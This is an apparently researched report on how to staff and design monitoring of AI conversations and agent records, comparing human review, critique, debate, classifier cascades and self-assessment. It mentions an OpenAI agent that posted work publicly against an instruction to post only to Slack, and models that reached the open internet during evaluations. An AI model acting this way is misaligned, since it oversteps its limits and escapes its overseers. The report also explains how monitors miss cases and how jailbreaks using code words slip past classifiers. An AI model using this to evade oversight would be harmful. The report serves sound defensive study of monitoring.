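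These miss rates may not hold for people reading transcripts. The laboratory tasks mostly involve spotting a shape in a picture within seconds, and some of the misses come from haste. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing "absent" before they have finished looking. Someone who spends five minutes on a conversation is less likely to clear it out of habit. However, Sawyer and Hancock found in 2018 that people also became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer.

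Other explanations for why people miss rare targets apply to reading at least as well as to visual search. Searchers who expect to find nothing may give up sooner, and a reviewer may likewise skim the second half of a long transcript. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Reviewers' attention seems likely to wander in a similar way when they clear hundreds of harmless conversations in a row.

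Reviewers are affected by how rare harm is in their queue, whatever its rate in the whole traffic. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one flag in 1,065 (about 0.09%) is harmful, which is in the range where the game's players missed most items. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one flag in 12 is harmful, close to the 10% that many of these experiments use as their low-prevalence condition. Suppose reviewers missed 30% of the 94 harmful flags in the first queue and 7% of the same 94 in the second. They would catch 66 in the first and 87 in the second. Reducing false alarms may therefore improve reviewers' recall as well as reduce how many reviewers the company needs.

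Planting known cases can partly restore attention. Becker and colleagues had students search for the letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 known targets to every 250 ordinary trials, with feedback after each known target, improved detection in the ordinary trials without raising false alarms. In a later eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the known targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone is not enough.

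But the benefit did not extend to kinds of target that were never planted. When people searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. Planted fraud cases therefore probably won't help reviewers notice unfamiliar agent behaviour, and a good score on those cases is not evidence that reviewers would notice it.

Findings on planted cases are also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers did not detect more cancers with inserted cases than when two people read each scan. Planting cases at the rate Becker and colleagues used adds 20% to the reading, which requires 278 more people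 for a team of 1,390 but only 3 more for a team of 15.

### Alert fatigue

Security operations centres had too many alerts for their analysts long before anyone monitored chatbots. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of these teams could not keep up. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. In one large centre that Ndichu and colleagues discuss, only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. An alert there was about a tenth as likely to be real as one in the invented deployment's worst queue.

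Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the rate of false positives, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. A centre has alert fatigue when at least one of these measures exceeds what it can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, or trusting the severity score that their software assigns, and a capable attacker can exploit these shortcuts to avoid detection.

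It is well established that analysts have too many alerts, but there is less evidence that this makes them less accurate. Ndichu and colleagues base the claim that accuracy falls mainly on analysts' own reports. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested it directly by asking people to play a junior analyst and decide which of 50 alarms to pass on to a senior colleague. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. Half the alarms were false for a group of 25 people, and 86% were false for a group of 26.

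The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. Only a third of the alarms its typical member passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

The lower base rate, rather than worse judgement, explains nearly all of the fall in precision. On average, the group with fewer false alarms passed on 78% of the real alarms and, judging by its precision, about 20% of the false ones. At those rates, it would have passed on about 5.5 of the other group's 7 real alarms and 8.4 of its 43 false ones, giving a precision of 39%. The other group's average was 42%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly.

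The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms slow people down, and almost none that they impair judgement. But it doesn't rule out that effect. Average recall was 69% with many false alarms and 78% with fewer, and each person saw only seven real alarms, so chance could have produced that gap or hidden a larger one. The sessions also lasted only about an hour, while reviewers do the job for months.

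### Long records and expert subjects

A five-minute review is realistic for a short chat, but not for code. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the language and could run the code and look things up, but they still took about 50 minutes per answer, even though the programs were usually short. Language models caught substantially more of the errors inserted into the code than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the errors.

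If one in ten of the 1,094 daily flags is such a case and takes 50 minutes, and the rest take 5, the team needs 29 reviewers on duty instead of 15.

Long agent records are also harder to judge correctly because the evidence can be spread across many steps. For example, OpenAI's model posted its work publicly despite an earlier instruction to post only to Slack. If a reviewer must notice three separate steps to understand a case and has an independent 90% chance of noticing each, the reviewer will notice all three only about 73% of the time.

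One response is to split a record among several reviewers. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *TRUST* for the written reasoning of language models, which they consider too long to check by hand. Their system breaks the reasoning into small steps, sends each to a computer program, a language model or a person according to its difficulty, and combines the votes. In an illustrative calculation, they assume that a person misjudges a step 30% of the time. If errors are independent, a majority of five people would then be right 84% of the time, but this would take five times as much reading.

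Splitting the reasoning among auditors works badly for misconduct that is visible only across a sequence of steps. Huang and colleagues give each auditor disconnected pieces to protect the model's owner from copying, so an auditor might see a public post but not the instruction that forbade it. They also tested the system with 15 human auditors, too few to establish how reliable human auditors are or whether the method would work on live traffic.

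### Critique: an AI points out problems

In critique, a language model lists possible problems in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to do this. The model is now old, but their experiment still shows how people use this kind of help.

The researchers needed errors whose location they knew, so contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each one, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. Each comment CriticGPT writes quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it.

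Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. For errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. They didn't find more problems than CriticGPT did alone, but their critiques included fewer invented ones.

The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. Security reviewers who used a critic this way would mostly remove its false alarms. They would improve recall much less, because they would rarely find a harmful passage that the critic had missed.

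McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When second readers rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% that poorly. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference does not measure how much critiques improve people's judgment. Some of it comes from choosing worse answers to recheck, and some may come from readers simply believing the critique.

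There is less evidence on AI help for security analysts. In a small experiment in *ContextBuddy* (2025), AI guidance raised people's accuracy in classifying alerts from 65.4% to 86.5% under one study design, but not under another.

### Debate: two AIs argue and a person decides

Debate is based on the idea that a false claim is easier to see through when a capable opponent is trying to expose it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having language models debate questions about science-fiction stories. The judge could not read the stories the debaters had read, which simulated overseeing a model that knows more than its overseer.

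Each debate had three rounds and ran to at most 900 words. In each round, both models saw the earlier rounds and then wrote up to 150 words each, at the same time. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine. In one version, the judge could ask questions between rounds. Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the model.

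Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Asking questions during a debate didn't improve their accuracy. Khan and colleagues selected these 21 judges from an original 30 after a test.

Consultancy resembles the usual arrangement in monitoring, where a model reviewer flags a conversation and explains why. Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive lowered the accuracy of a language model acting as judge, while making debaters more persuasive raised it. A persuasive explanation from a single model can therefore make a reviewer's decision worse. Asking a second model to argue that the conversation is harmless would give the reviewer an opposing argument to compare with the first.

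The judges' confidence also helped indicate which verdicts were correct. They were at least 75% confident in their debate verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A monitoring team could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist.

Applying the 88% to monitoring is risky because each question in the experiment had one right and one wrong answer, and either side was equally likely to be right. Suppose judges were 88% accurate on both the harmful and the harmless conversations in the queue of 1,094. They would recognise 83 of the 94 harmful ones but misjudge 120 of the 1,000 harmless ones as harmful, so most of the users they acted against would be innocent.

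Debate also depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Monitoring suits it fairly well because the debating models can take genuine quotations from the transcript. But the transcript can't establish who the user is, so two models arguing over whether someone is a thief or a hired security tester may have nothing conclusive to quote. Khan and colleagues add that their models had been trained to be honest, and that debate might work less well with deceptive ones.

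### When the overseen model is much stronger

A method that helps a person oversee today's model may fail with a more capable one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight fails, using Elo ratings. These come from chess and turn a difference in strength into a probability of winning:

probability that the stronger player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

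where *d* is the difference in rating. At 400 points, the stronger player wins about 91% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models of different general ability play four games that represent kinds of oversight: debate, Mafia (a party game about finding hidden liars), a war game, and a search for a back door that an opponent had planted in code. Skill in each game rose with general ability, but only within a range. Models below that range were too weak to play properly, and extra ability above it no longer helped.

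They then used these results to calculate how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. If the final model were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for back doors and 9.4% in the war game. The rates would fall further for stronger systems.

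Human reviewers have no rating on this scale, so these percentages don't predict how often a person would succeed. The differences between the games are more useful. Debate did best by a wide margin, but finding a back door is closer to what a reviewer does with an agent's code. The estimates are more relevant to misbehaving models than to most misuse, because a better model doesn't make a user's request for a fraudulent invoice harder for a reviewer to understand.

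### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough. It can cancel the benefit of AI help, and it is hardest to notice when the machine is usually right.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. The model can read and run the whole codebase, so it finds more serious errors and raises fewer false alarms than a model that sees only the change. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

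When the model comments on a change, the author alters the code in 52.7% of cases. Trębacz and colleagues credit it with stopping several critical failures, and fewer accepted changes later needed repairs. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but 52.7% isn't its precision, because an engineer may accept a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. In a 2025 talk of the same title, Trębacz said she had repeatedly thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after an hour's work that it was right. OpenAI also hired very experienced engineers to assess the comments, and they too found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written.

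OpenAI chose to let the model miss some errors so that its comments would be reliable. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth the reader's time, and express its value as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The reasoning is that engineers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Monitoring teams face the same problem with false alarms, but a missed case may do far more harm than a missed bug.

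This choice also makes over-reliance more dangerous. Engineers learn that the model's comments are usually worth reading, and may conclude that a change with no comments is safe. That conclusion depends on the model's recall, and OpenAI gave up some recall to get better comments. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", and Trębacz said in the talk that people were already starting to rely on the review as proof of safety. She thought the problem was not yet prominent, judging by how many errors got past the review.

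Another weakness is that the reviewing model also writes much of the code, so it may overlook its own characteristic mistakes. Developers revised the code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by AI, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. The comments on AI code may be worse, or people may look less carefully at code they did not write.

A company can measure automation bias by giving reviewers known cases with and without the AI's verdict, including cases where the verdict is wrong. Suppose the test uses 1,000 harmful conversations, and the AI recognises 900. The results might look like this:

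| | AI verdict right (900) | AI verdict wrong (100) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without the AI | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Reviewers with the AI | 855 | 40 | 895 |

With AI help, reviewers' overall recall rises from 80% to almost 90%, but they catch only half as many of the cases the AI missed as they did alone. Those are the cases the company most needs people for. Reviewers also reject 45 of the AI's correct verdicts and fix only 40 wrong ones, so they do slightly worse than the AI alone.

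Reviewers can guard against this by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's verdict, but they then have to read the whole case, so the verdict saves them no time. A compromise is to show them the passages the AI flags as suspicious without its conclusion, though this still draws their attention away from the rest of the case.

### Which methods save reviewer time

Most of these methods make each decision more accurate but require more reading. The table applies them to the queue of 1,094 conversations a day. The debate figure comes from Khan and colleagues, whose judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least 9 minutes each across all the methods they tested. The times for critique and for reading extracts are assumptions.

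| Method | Minutes per conversation | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads it | 5 | 15 |
| The same, with one planted case for every five real ones | 6 | 18 |
| One reviewer reads it and checks an AI critique | 7 | 21 |
| Two reviewers read it | 10 | 30 |
| One reviewer judges a debate instead of reading it | 9 | 27 |
| One reviewer reads it, and one conversation in ten also gets a debate | 5.9 | 18 |
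| One reviewer reads only the passages that an AI quotes | 2 | 6 |

Debate can save time on long records. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 2,300 words in the time that one of the judgements took, so reading the original is quicker for a conversation shorter than that. For an agent record as long as a novel, a debate could save hours if the debaters reliably bring up the important steps.

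Reading only extracts saves the most time, but it gives the AI control over what the reviewer sees. If the AI quotes the incriminating passage in 90% of harmful conversations and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, the team catches 68 of the 94, compared with 75 when it reads the conversations in full. The nine reviewers this frees can't make up the difference by searching the rest of the traffic, because the classifier missed only 6 harmful conversations.

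If there were only six reviewers to begin with, however, they would catch more harmful conversations by reading extracts than by reading in full. They could read 432 of the 1,094 conversations in full and, if they took them in no particular order, would catch about 30 harmful ones. If they read extracts from all 1,094, they would catch 68.

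## Building an automated first pass that decides what people read

In the hypothetical deployment, a team of 15 can read the day's queue only if the false-positive rate is 0.01%, which keeps the queue to about 1,100 conversations. A single classifier rarely reaches that rate without missing much of what it should catch. A cascade, which runs heavier checks only on the conversations a light check has flagged, can come closer.

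### OpenAI's monitoring layers

In its October 2026 account, OpenAI describes four automated layers of monitoring, numbered 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, and layer 3 is an automated investigation that comes before any human response. These layers monitor internal traffic, where OpenAI can find out who started a task and what the agent had permission to do. A company monitoring its customers often can't find this out. OpenAI treats outside use of its model Astra separately.

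Layer 0 has to need very little compute if it is to run on everything. A language model calculates thousands of internal numbers for every token it reads or writes. A simple probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *c*.

Here the *h* values are the internal numbers, the *w* values are the weights and *c* is a constant. Engineers fit the weights and *c* to labelled examples. With 10,000 internal numbers, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, whereas a large language model needs billions to produce those numbers.

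Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this method to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes that detect it in real time.

A probe gives a score without a reason, and engineers have to refit it for each new model because the internal numbers mean something different in each one. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't read those numbers, but it can use a small text classifier instead. Anthropic builds the classifiers for its customers' traffic by prompting or fine-tuning Claude models for particular kinds of harm.

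The accuracy of the model reviewer in layer 1 depends on which text it reads. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier version of OpenAI's system, which had a single automated layer. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each finished session, including the agent's tool use and written reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors that could read an agent's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that could read only its actions and answers. Larger models were generally better monitors, and letting a monitor think for longer helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning. OpenAI warned that changes in training could make models' reasoning less informative, so a team should also know how well its automated reviewer works without it.

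Reading a user's request and the model's answer separately can also hide an attack. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, in which "food flavorings" is a code word for chemical reagents. An answer about using food flavourings looks harmless until someone reads it next to the request. In its newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together, and attempts to break through succeeded less than half as often. The change required more computation. A cascade helps limit this by running the check that reads the most text on only a small share of the traffic.

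An investigating agent can look beyond the conversation. For the OpenAI model that posted its work on GitHub, it could search for the instruction to post only to Slack and compare it with what the model did. This takes much more compute than reading one transcript. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost roughly $300 per transcript, although that includes analysing a message board with 1.2 million file fragments. According to Hall and Thompson, METR repeatedly asked OpenAI for more capacity, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At $300 a case, investigating 100,000 flags a day would cost $30 million, compared with about $330,000 for 1,085 flags. Routine cases should cost far less, but the agent still belongs near the end of the cascade.

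OpenAI wants its responders to intervene before an incident escalates, so alerts have to reach them in time. The earlier version couldn't do this because it analyzed sessions only after they had ended. It produced roughly 1,000 alerts in five months, or about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one carefully.

Anthropic used the source of flagged transcripts to shorten the list its staff had to read, after a setting had switched off both its filters for biological weapons and the records those filters normally keep. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the search. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people had sent in the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, or deliberate attacks to test the model. Staff read the remaining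 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

People therefore read 92 transcripts out of roughly 133 million chats. But Anthropic also wrote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such an attacker's chats would be among the 378, and about one in ten of those could still be harmful even though a sample of 30 was clean. One reviewer could have read the other 348 in about five days.

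### What a second stage saves and loses

Suppose the first classifier in the invented deployment has the same 94% recall and 1% false-positive rate as in the staffing estimate. A model reviewer then reads its flags, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Stage | Conversations it examines | Harmful ones among them | Conversations it passes on | Harmful ones it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
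| Classifier | 10,000,000 | 100 | 100,093 | 94 |
| Model reviewer | 100,093 | 94 | 1,085 | 85 |

The company now needs 15 reviewers on duty instead of 1,390. It misses 9 more harmful conversations, and total recall falls to 0.94 × 0.90, or about 85%. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful conversations they read, they act on 68 of the original 100.

Raising the classifier's threshold would also shorten the queue, but the classifier would then miss more harmful conversations. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with 94% recall at a 1% false-positive rate has only about 56% recall at 0.01%. The cascade has 85% recall at nearly the same false-positive rate because the model reviewer adds new evidence instead of applying a stricter cutoff to the same score.

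Using the model reviewer alone wouldn't work either. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all harmless conversations, people would again have to review about 100,000 false alarms, and the company would pay for the model to read 100 times as much. Using both checks shrinks the queue because people see a harmless conversation only if both checks wrongly flag it, which happens to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of harmless conversations.

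Anthropic needed more than one automated stage when it searched for models that had reached the open internet during evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that a first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, for closer review. At 5 minutes each, one person would need about 128,000 working days to read them. Anthropic used its own models, along with tools for examining their internal workings, to establish what had happened. It found four incidents, one of which happened in January and went unnoticed until August.

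### When two stages make the same mistakes

The figure of 1,085 is correct if the company measured the model reviewer's 90% and 1% rates on conversations that the classifier had flagged. If it measured them on ordinary traffic, the calculation assumes that the two stages err independently. This means the model reviewer is equally likely to flag a harmless conversation whether or not the classifier flagged it, and the same holds for harmful conversations.

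That assumption is doubtful for false alarms. The harmless conversations that a classifier flags include violent fiction, security coursework and questions from worried parents, and these are also the most likely to mislead a model reviewer. If the model reviewer wrongly forwards 5% of them instead of 1%, people receive about 5,085 cases a day and the company needs 71 human reviewers. In the worst case, the model reviewer makes all the same mistakes as the classifier and removes none of the 100,000 false alarms.

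If one stage has 94% recall and the other has 90%, both stages flag between 84% and 90% of harmful conversations, depending on how their errors overlap. The share is highest when they miss the same conversations, because the model reviewer then misses fewer of those that reach it. A shared blind spot therefore doesn't reduce the cascade's recall below what it would be if their errors were independent. But improving only one stage won't help with those conversations, because the other still stops them. For example, if both stages mistake specialist biology for coursework, retraining only the classifier sends more of it to a model reviewer that discards it.

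A team can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing each stage on what the previous one sends it. It would test the model reviewer on a sample of the classifier's flags, with enough known harmful conversations added to measure recall.

### Setting the threshold

A company can set the threshold by comparing the expected cost of a miss with the cost of a review. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is harmful, *q* the chance that a reviewer recognises it if it is, *M* the cost of missing it and *C* the cost of reading it. A review is worthwhile if *pqM* is greater than *C*, or

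*p* > *C* / (*qM*).

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 5-minute review costs $5. With *q* at 80% and a miss costing $10,000, the company should read any conversation with at least a 1 in 1,600 chance of being harmful.

The same formula shows whether the second stage discards too much. The model reviewer drops about 99,000 of the classifier's flags, and about one in 10,500 of these is harmful. Reading them all would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about $66,000. Missing a spam campaign will usually cost less than that, but missing a planned shooting would cost far more, so the model reviewer should have a lower threshold for passing on threats to life than for passing on spam.

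This method needs scores that match the probability of harm in the deployment. Suppose engineers train a classifier on examples of which half are harmful, and it gives a conversation a score of 99%. In the training data, that score was 99 times as common among harmful conversations as among harmless ones. In the deployment, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 99,999 to 1, so the odds that this one is harmful are 99 to 99,999, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Putting 99% into the formula would badly overestimate the value of a review.

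Alternatively, a company can start from its review budget. If fifteen reviewers can read 1,080 conversations a day, the system sends them the 1,080 with the highest scores, and the lowest score among those becomes the threshold. The company doesn't have to decide how bad a missed conversation is, and no backlog forms. But when harmful traffic doubles, the threshold rises and people still read the same number of cases, so queue statistics don't show the additional misses.

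A team with a fixed budget can still work out the price it implicitly puts on a miss. If the last conversation on the list has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful, stopping there makes sense only if a miss costs less than $5 × 500 / 0.8, or $3,125. A manager who thinks that figure is too low can use it to argue for more reviewers.

Automatic measures that are mild and easy to reverse can have a lower threshold than permanent bans. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes one such measure for users who try to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). ChatGPT shows a warning and points the user towards help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI may restrict the account for longer, close it or report the user to the authorities. A mistaken pause still harms an innocent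 user, but much less than a mistaken report to the authorities.

### Severity and uncertainty

When more cases arrive than people can read, the order in which they review the cases determines which ones go unread. The cases below are invented, and their severity is rated from 1 to 1,000.

| Suspected harm | Probability, *p* | Severity | *p* × severity | Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
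| Spam campaign | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Invoice fraud | 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Help with a biological weapon | 3% | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Planned shooting | 90% | 500 | 450 | 0.09 |

Ranking by severity alone puts the weapons case first, although it is probably harmless. Ranking by probability times severity puts the shooting first and the weapons case second. Ranking by uncertainty puts the invoice fraud first and the weapons case last, because the fraud's probability is closest to 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

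For live cases, probability times severity is normally the best of these rankings, because the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible in the available time. Ranking by uncertainty is more useful for choosing which training examples to label, because labeling a conversation scored at 50% usually improves the classifier more than confirming a score near 0% or 100%. A team that uses one queue for both jobs will therefore get the order wrong for one of them.

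Uncertainty also matters in live cases if software would otherwise act alone. Let *F* be the cost of wrongly suspending an account. Without a reviewer, the software should suspend the account when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, and leave it open otherwise. A perfectly accurate reviewer would save the smaller of those two amounts. If a miss costs $10,000 and a wrongful suspension $100, the saving is greatest, at about $99, when *p* is close to 1%. At 50% it is $50, and at 99% only $1, because the software would almost certainly be right to suspend the account anyway. Review is most valuable when the two amounts are nearly equal, which may happen at a probability far from 50%. This reasoning doesn't apply where a law or company policy requires a person to decide.

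### How much recall a cheaper check gives up

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested how much a team loses by having a language model audit only some of an agent's actions. Their first stage, the gate, is a set of rules rather than a probe. Some rules cover a single action, such as a command that matches a certain pattern, and others cover a sequence, such as obtaining sensitive data and then sending data out. When an action triggers a rule, the auditing model examines it alongside the agent's recent steps and can block the action before it takes effect.

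They replayed 149 recorded runs of agents doing simulated office work, of which 81 were unsafe.

| | Model audits every action | Model audits only what the gate selects |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs flagged | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 59 of 81 (72.8%) |
| Safe runs flagged | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The gate cut the number of tokens by 69% and halved the false alarms, but the system caught seven fewer unsafe runs overall. It missed ten that the full audit caught. In five of these, the gate skipped the action that mattered. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the records identified only by number, so the rules couldn't tell what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditing model examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better rules would therefore recover only about half of these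 losses.

Both recall figures are generous. The auditing model's provider sometimes refused to process a record, apparently because it contained harmful content, and Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each refusal as a detection. Fourteen of the gated system's 59 detections depended on these refusals. Without counting refusals, its recall would be at least 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for the full audit. Zhang, Yang and Xu also used only runs on which two automatic judgements agreed, which excludes many of the ambiguous cases that human reviewers find difficult.

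The false-positive rate is even less certain, since 5.9% represents only four wrongly flagged runs. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, the gated system wrongly flagged 24.2%. Even at 5.9%, it would raise 590,000 false alarms a day in the hypothetical deployment. The gate effectively reduces what the auditing model has to read, but its alerts would need further stages of filtering before people reviewed them.

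Zhang, Yang and Xu had a language model rewrite the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, and kept a change only if it raised

*J* = recall − false-positive rate − *λ* × (token cost / original token cost).

They set *λ*, the weight on cost, to 0.1. *J* gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as one of false positives. Equal weighting is reasonable when safe and unsafe runs are about equally common, as they were in the test. In the invented deployment, one point of recall is a single harmful conversation and one point of false positives is 100,000 harmless ones. At $5 a review, catching one more harmful conversation would justify spending about $500,000 under *J*. A team that borrows the method should replace these weights with its own costs.

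A better classifier can shorten the queue without lowering recall. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reports. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). A similar improvement would reduce the queue of 1,085 to about 560, enough work for eight reviewers. But the estimate compares the two tools only with each other, so it doesn't measure how many abusive images both miss.

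Results from companies that tried the classifier early vary widely. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure excludes lower-confidence flags, and the second counts bans instead of confirmed images. The two companies may also have very different base rates, so another company can't use either figure to predict the precision it would get.

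### Self-assessment by the model that had the conversation

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

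Self-assessment needs little compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate model would have to read the whole conversation again, along with its own instructions. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the added compute at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some systems that use a separate model. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation that Claude later reads.

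Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with the flags of a stronger classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude picked out 78% of the conversations the classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The invented deployment assumes the same 94% and 1% for its first classifier, but its 94% is the share of harmful conversations caught, whereas the study measured agreement with another model.

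The gap between the two could be large. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of the truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 94% of those. Self-assessment's real recall is then at least 75%, and could be as high as 95% if it also catches everything the stronger classifier misses. The 78% may also be too low, since some of the stronger classifier's flags are presumably mistakes that Claude was right not to repeat. Some of the apparent false positives may be real harm that the stronger classifier overlooked. People would have to read a sample of the disagreements to find out.

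More capable models appear to be much better at self-assessment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested models of four sizes at a 1% false-positive rate, and recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data in another test, recall for the missing category barely fell. By contrast, a probe or small classifier trained on fixed categories is likely to do worst on a kind of misuse that nobody has labelled yet.

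In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that using Claude to assess its own conversations is circular, because a prompt that gets Claude to help with something harmful may also get it to judge the conversation acceptable. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting the conversation but took no part in it. O'Shei expects companies to use both, along with fixed limits that apply regardless of the model's reasoning.

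Anthropic's own test partly supports the objection. When the company used self-assessment to block attacks in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports, so about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did. Attackers can also see which message was blocked and try another wording. Anthropic instead uses the assessments for offline monitoring, which gives attackers no such signal. That makes it harder to learn how to evade the check, but a prompt that happens to mislead Claude both times will still get through.

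Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several. Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. According to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led the company to a group using Claude to automate scams. These finds are good evidence that self-assessment catches some misuse that the older checks miss, but they can't show how many conversations every check missed.

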